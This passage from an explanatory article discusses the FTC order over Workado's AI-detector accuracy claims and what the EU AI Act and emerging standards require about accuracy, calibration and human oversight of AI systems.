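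The order doesn't require calibration either, although one of the advertisements attached to the complaint made a claim about it. The advertisement told customers to read the tool's score as the probability that a person had written the text, but the FTC's only charge concerned the claim of 98% accuracy. The order would presumably cover a calibration claim in future, since it applies to any statement about effectiveness.

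### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires sellers of "high-risk" AI systems to publish accuracy figures. These systems include those used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and AI in certain regulated products. An ordinary shop's support assistant usually falls outside this group, but transparency duties under Article 50 may still apply to it, such as telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*.

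The European Commission's *Article 15* page says high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics. The Commission's *Article 13* page says the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where applicable, help the organisation using the system to interpret its output. If these rules had covered Workado's detector, its instructions would have needed to mention the drop in accuracy on non-academic text.

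Article 14 deals with authority. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output and to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The article does not require anyone to measure that tendency. Knowing that the shop's customers may rely too much on a reply would not show whether more or less than 40% of them check it.

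These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

None of the three articles mentions calibration, but the Act uses "accuracy" broadly. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) cites the Commission's explanation that the term means the system's ability to perform its intended task, rather than the statistical measure. The Act lets the seller choose the metrics but requires the seller to justify them. A seller could report calibration as one of them, and a system that displays "90%" would arguably need instructions saying whether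 that means nine right answers in ten. But a seller could also report a single accuracy figure and argue that it is appropriate.

Shrishak (2023) raised this problem early, writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission’s AI standardisation request* that accuracy is often misleading and is only one of many performance metrics. European standards are supposed to fill in the details, but the one on accuracy is at an early stage. DIN, the German standards body, lists the project's start date as 4 August 2026 on its *AI trustworthiness framework* page. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to describe procedures and leave the hard choices, including how many errors are acceptable, to sellers and regulators.

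The closest thing to a standard on confidence is an international proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body. *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* describes a planned document on the methods AI systems use to estimate their own uncertainty. If it is adopted, a buyer could cite it in a contract, but a standard alone doesn't oblige a seller to measure or publish anything.
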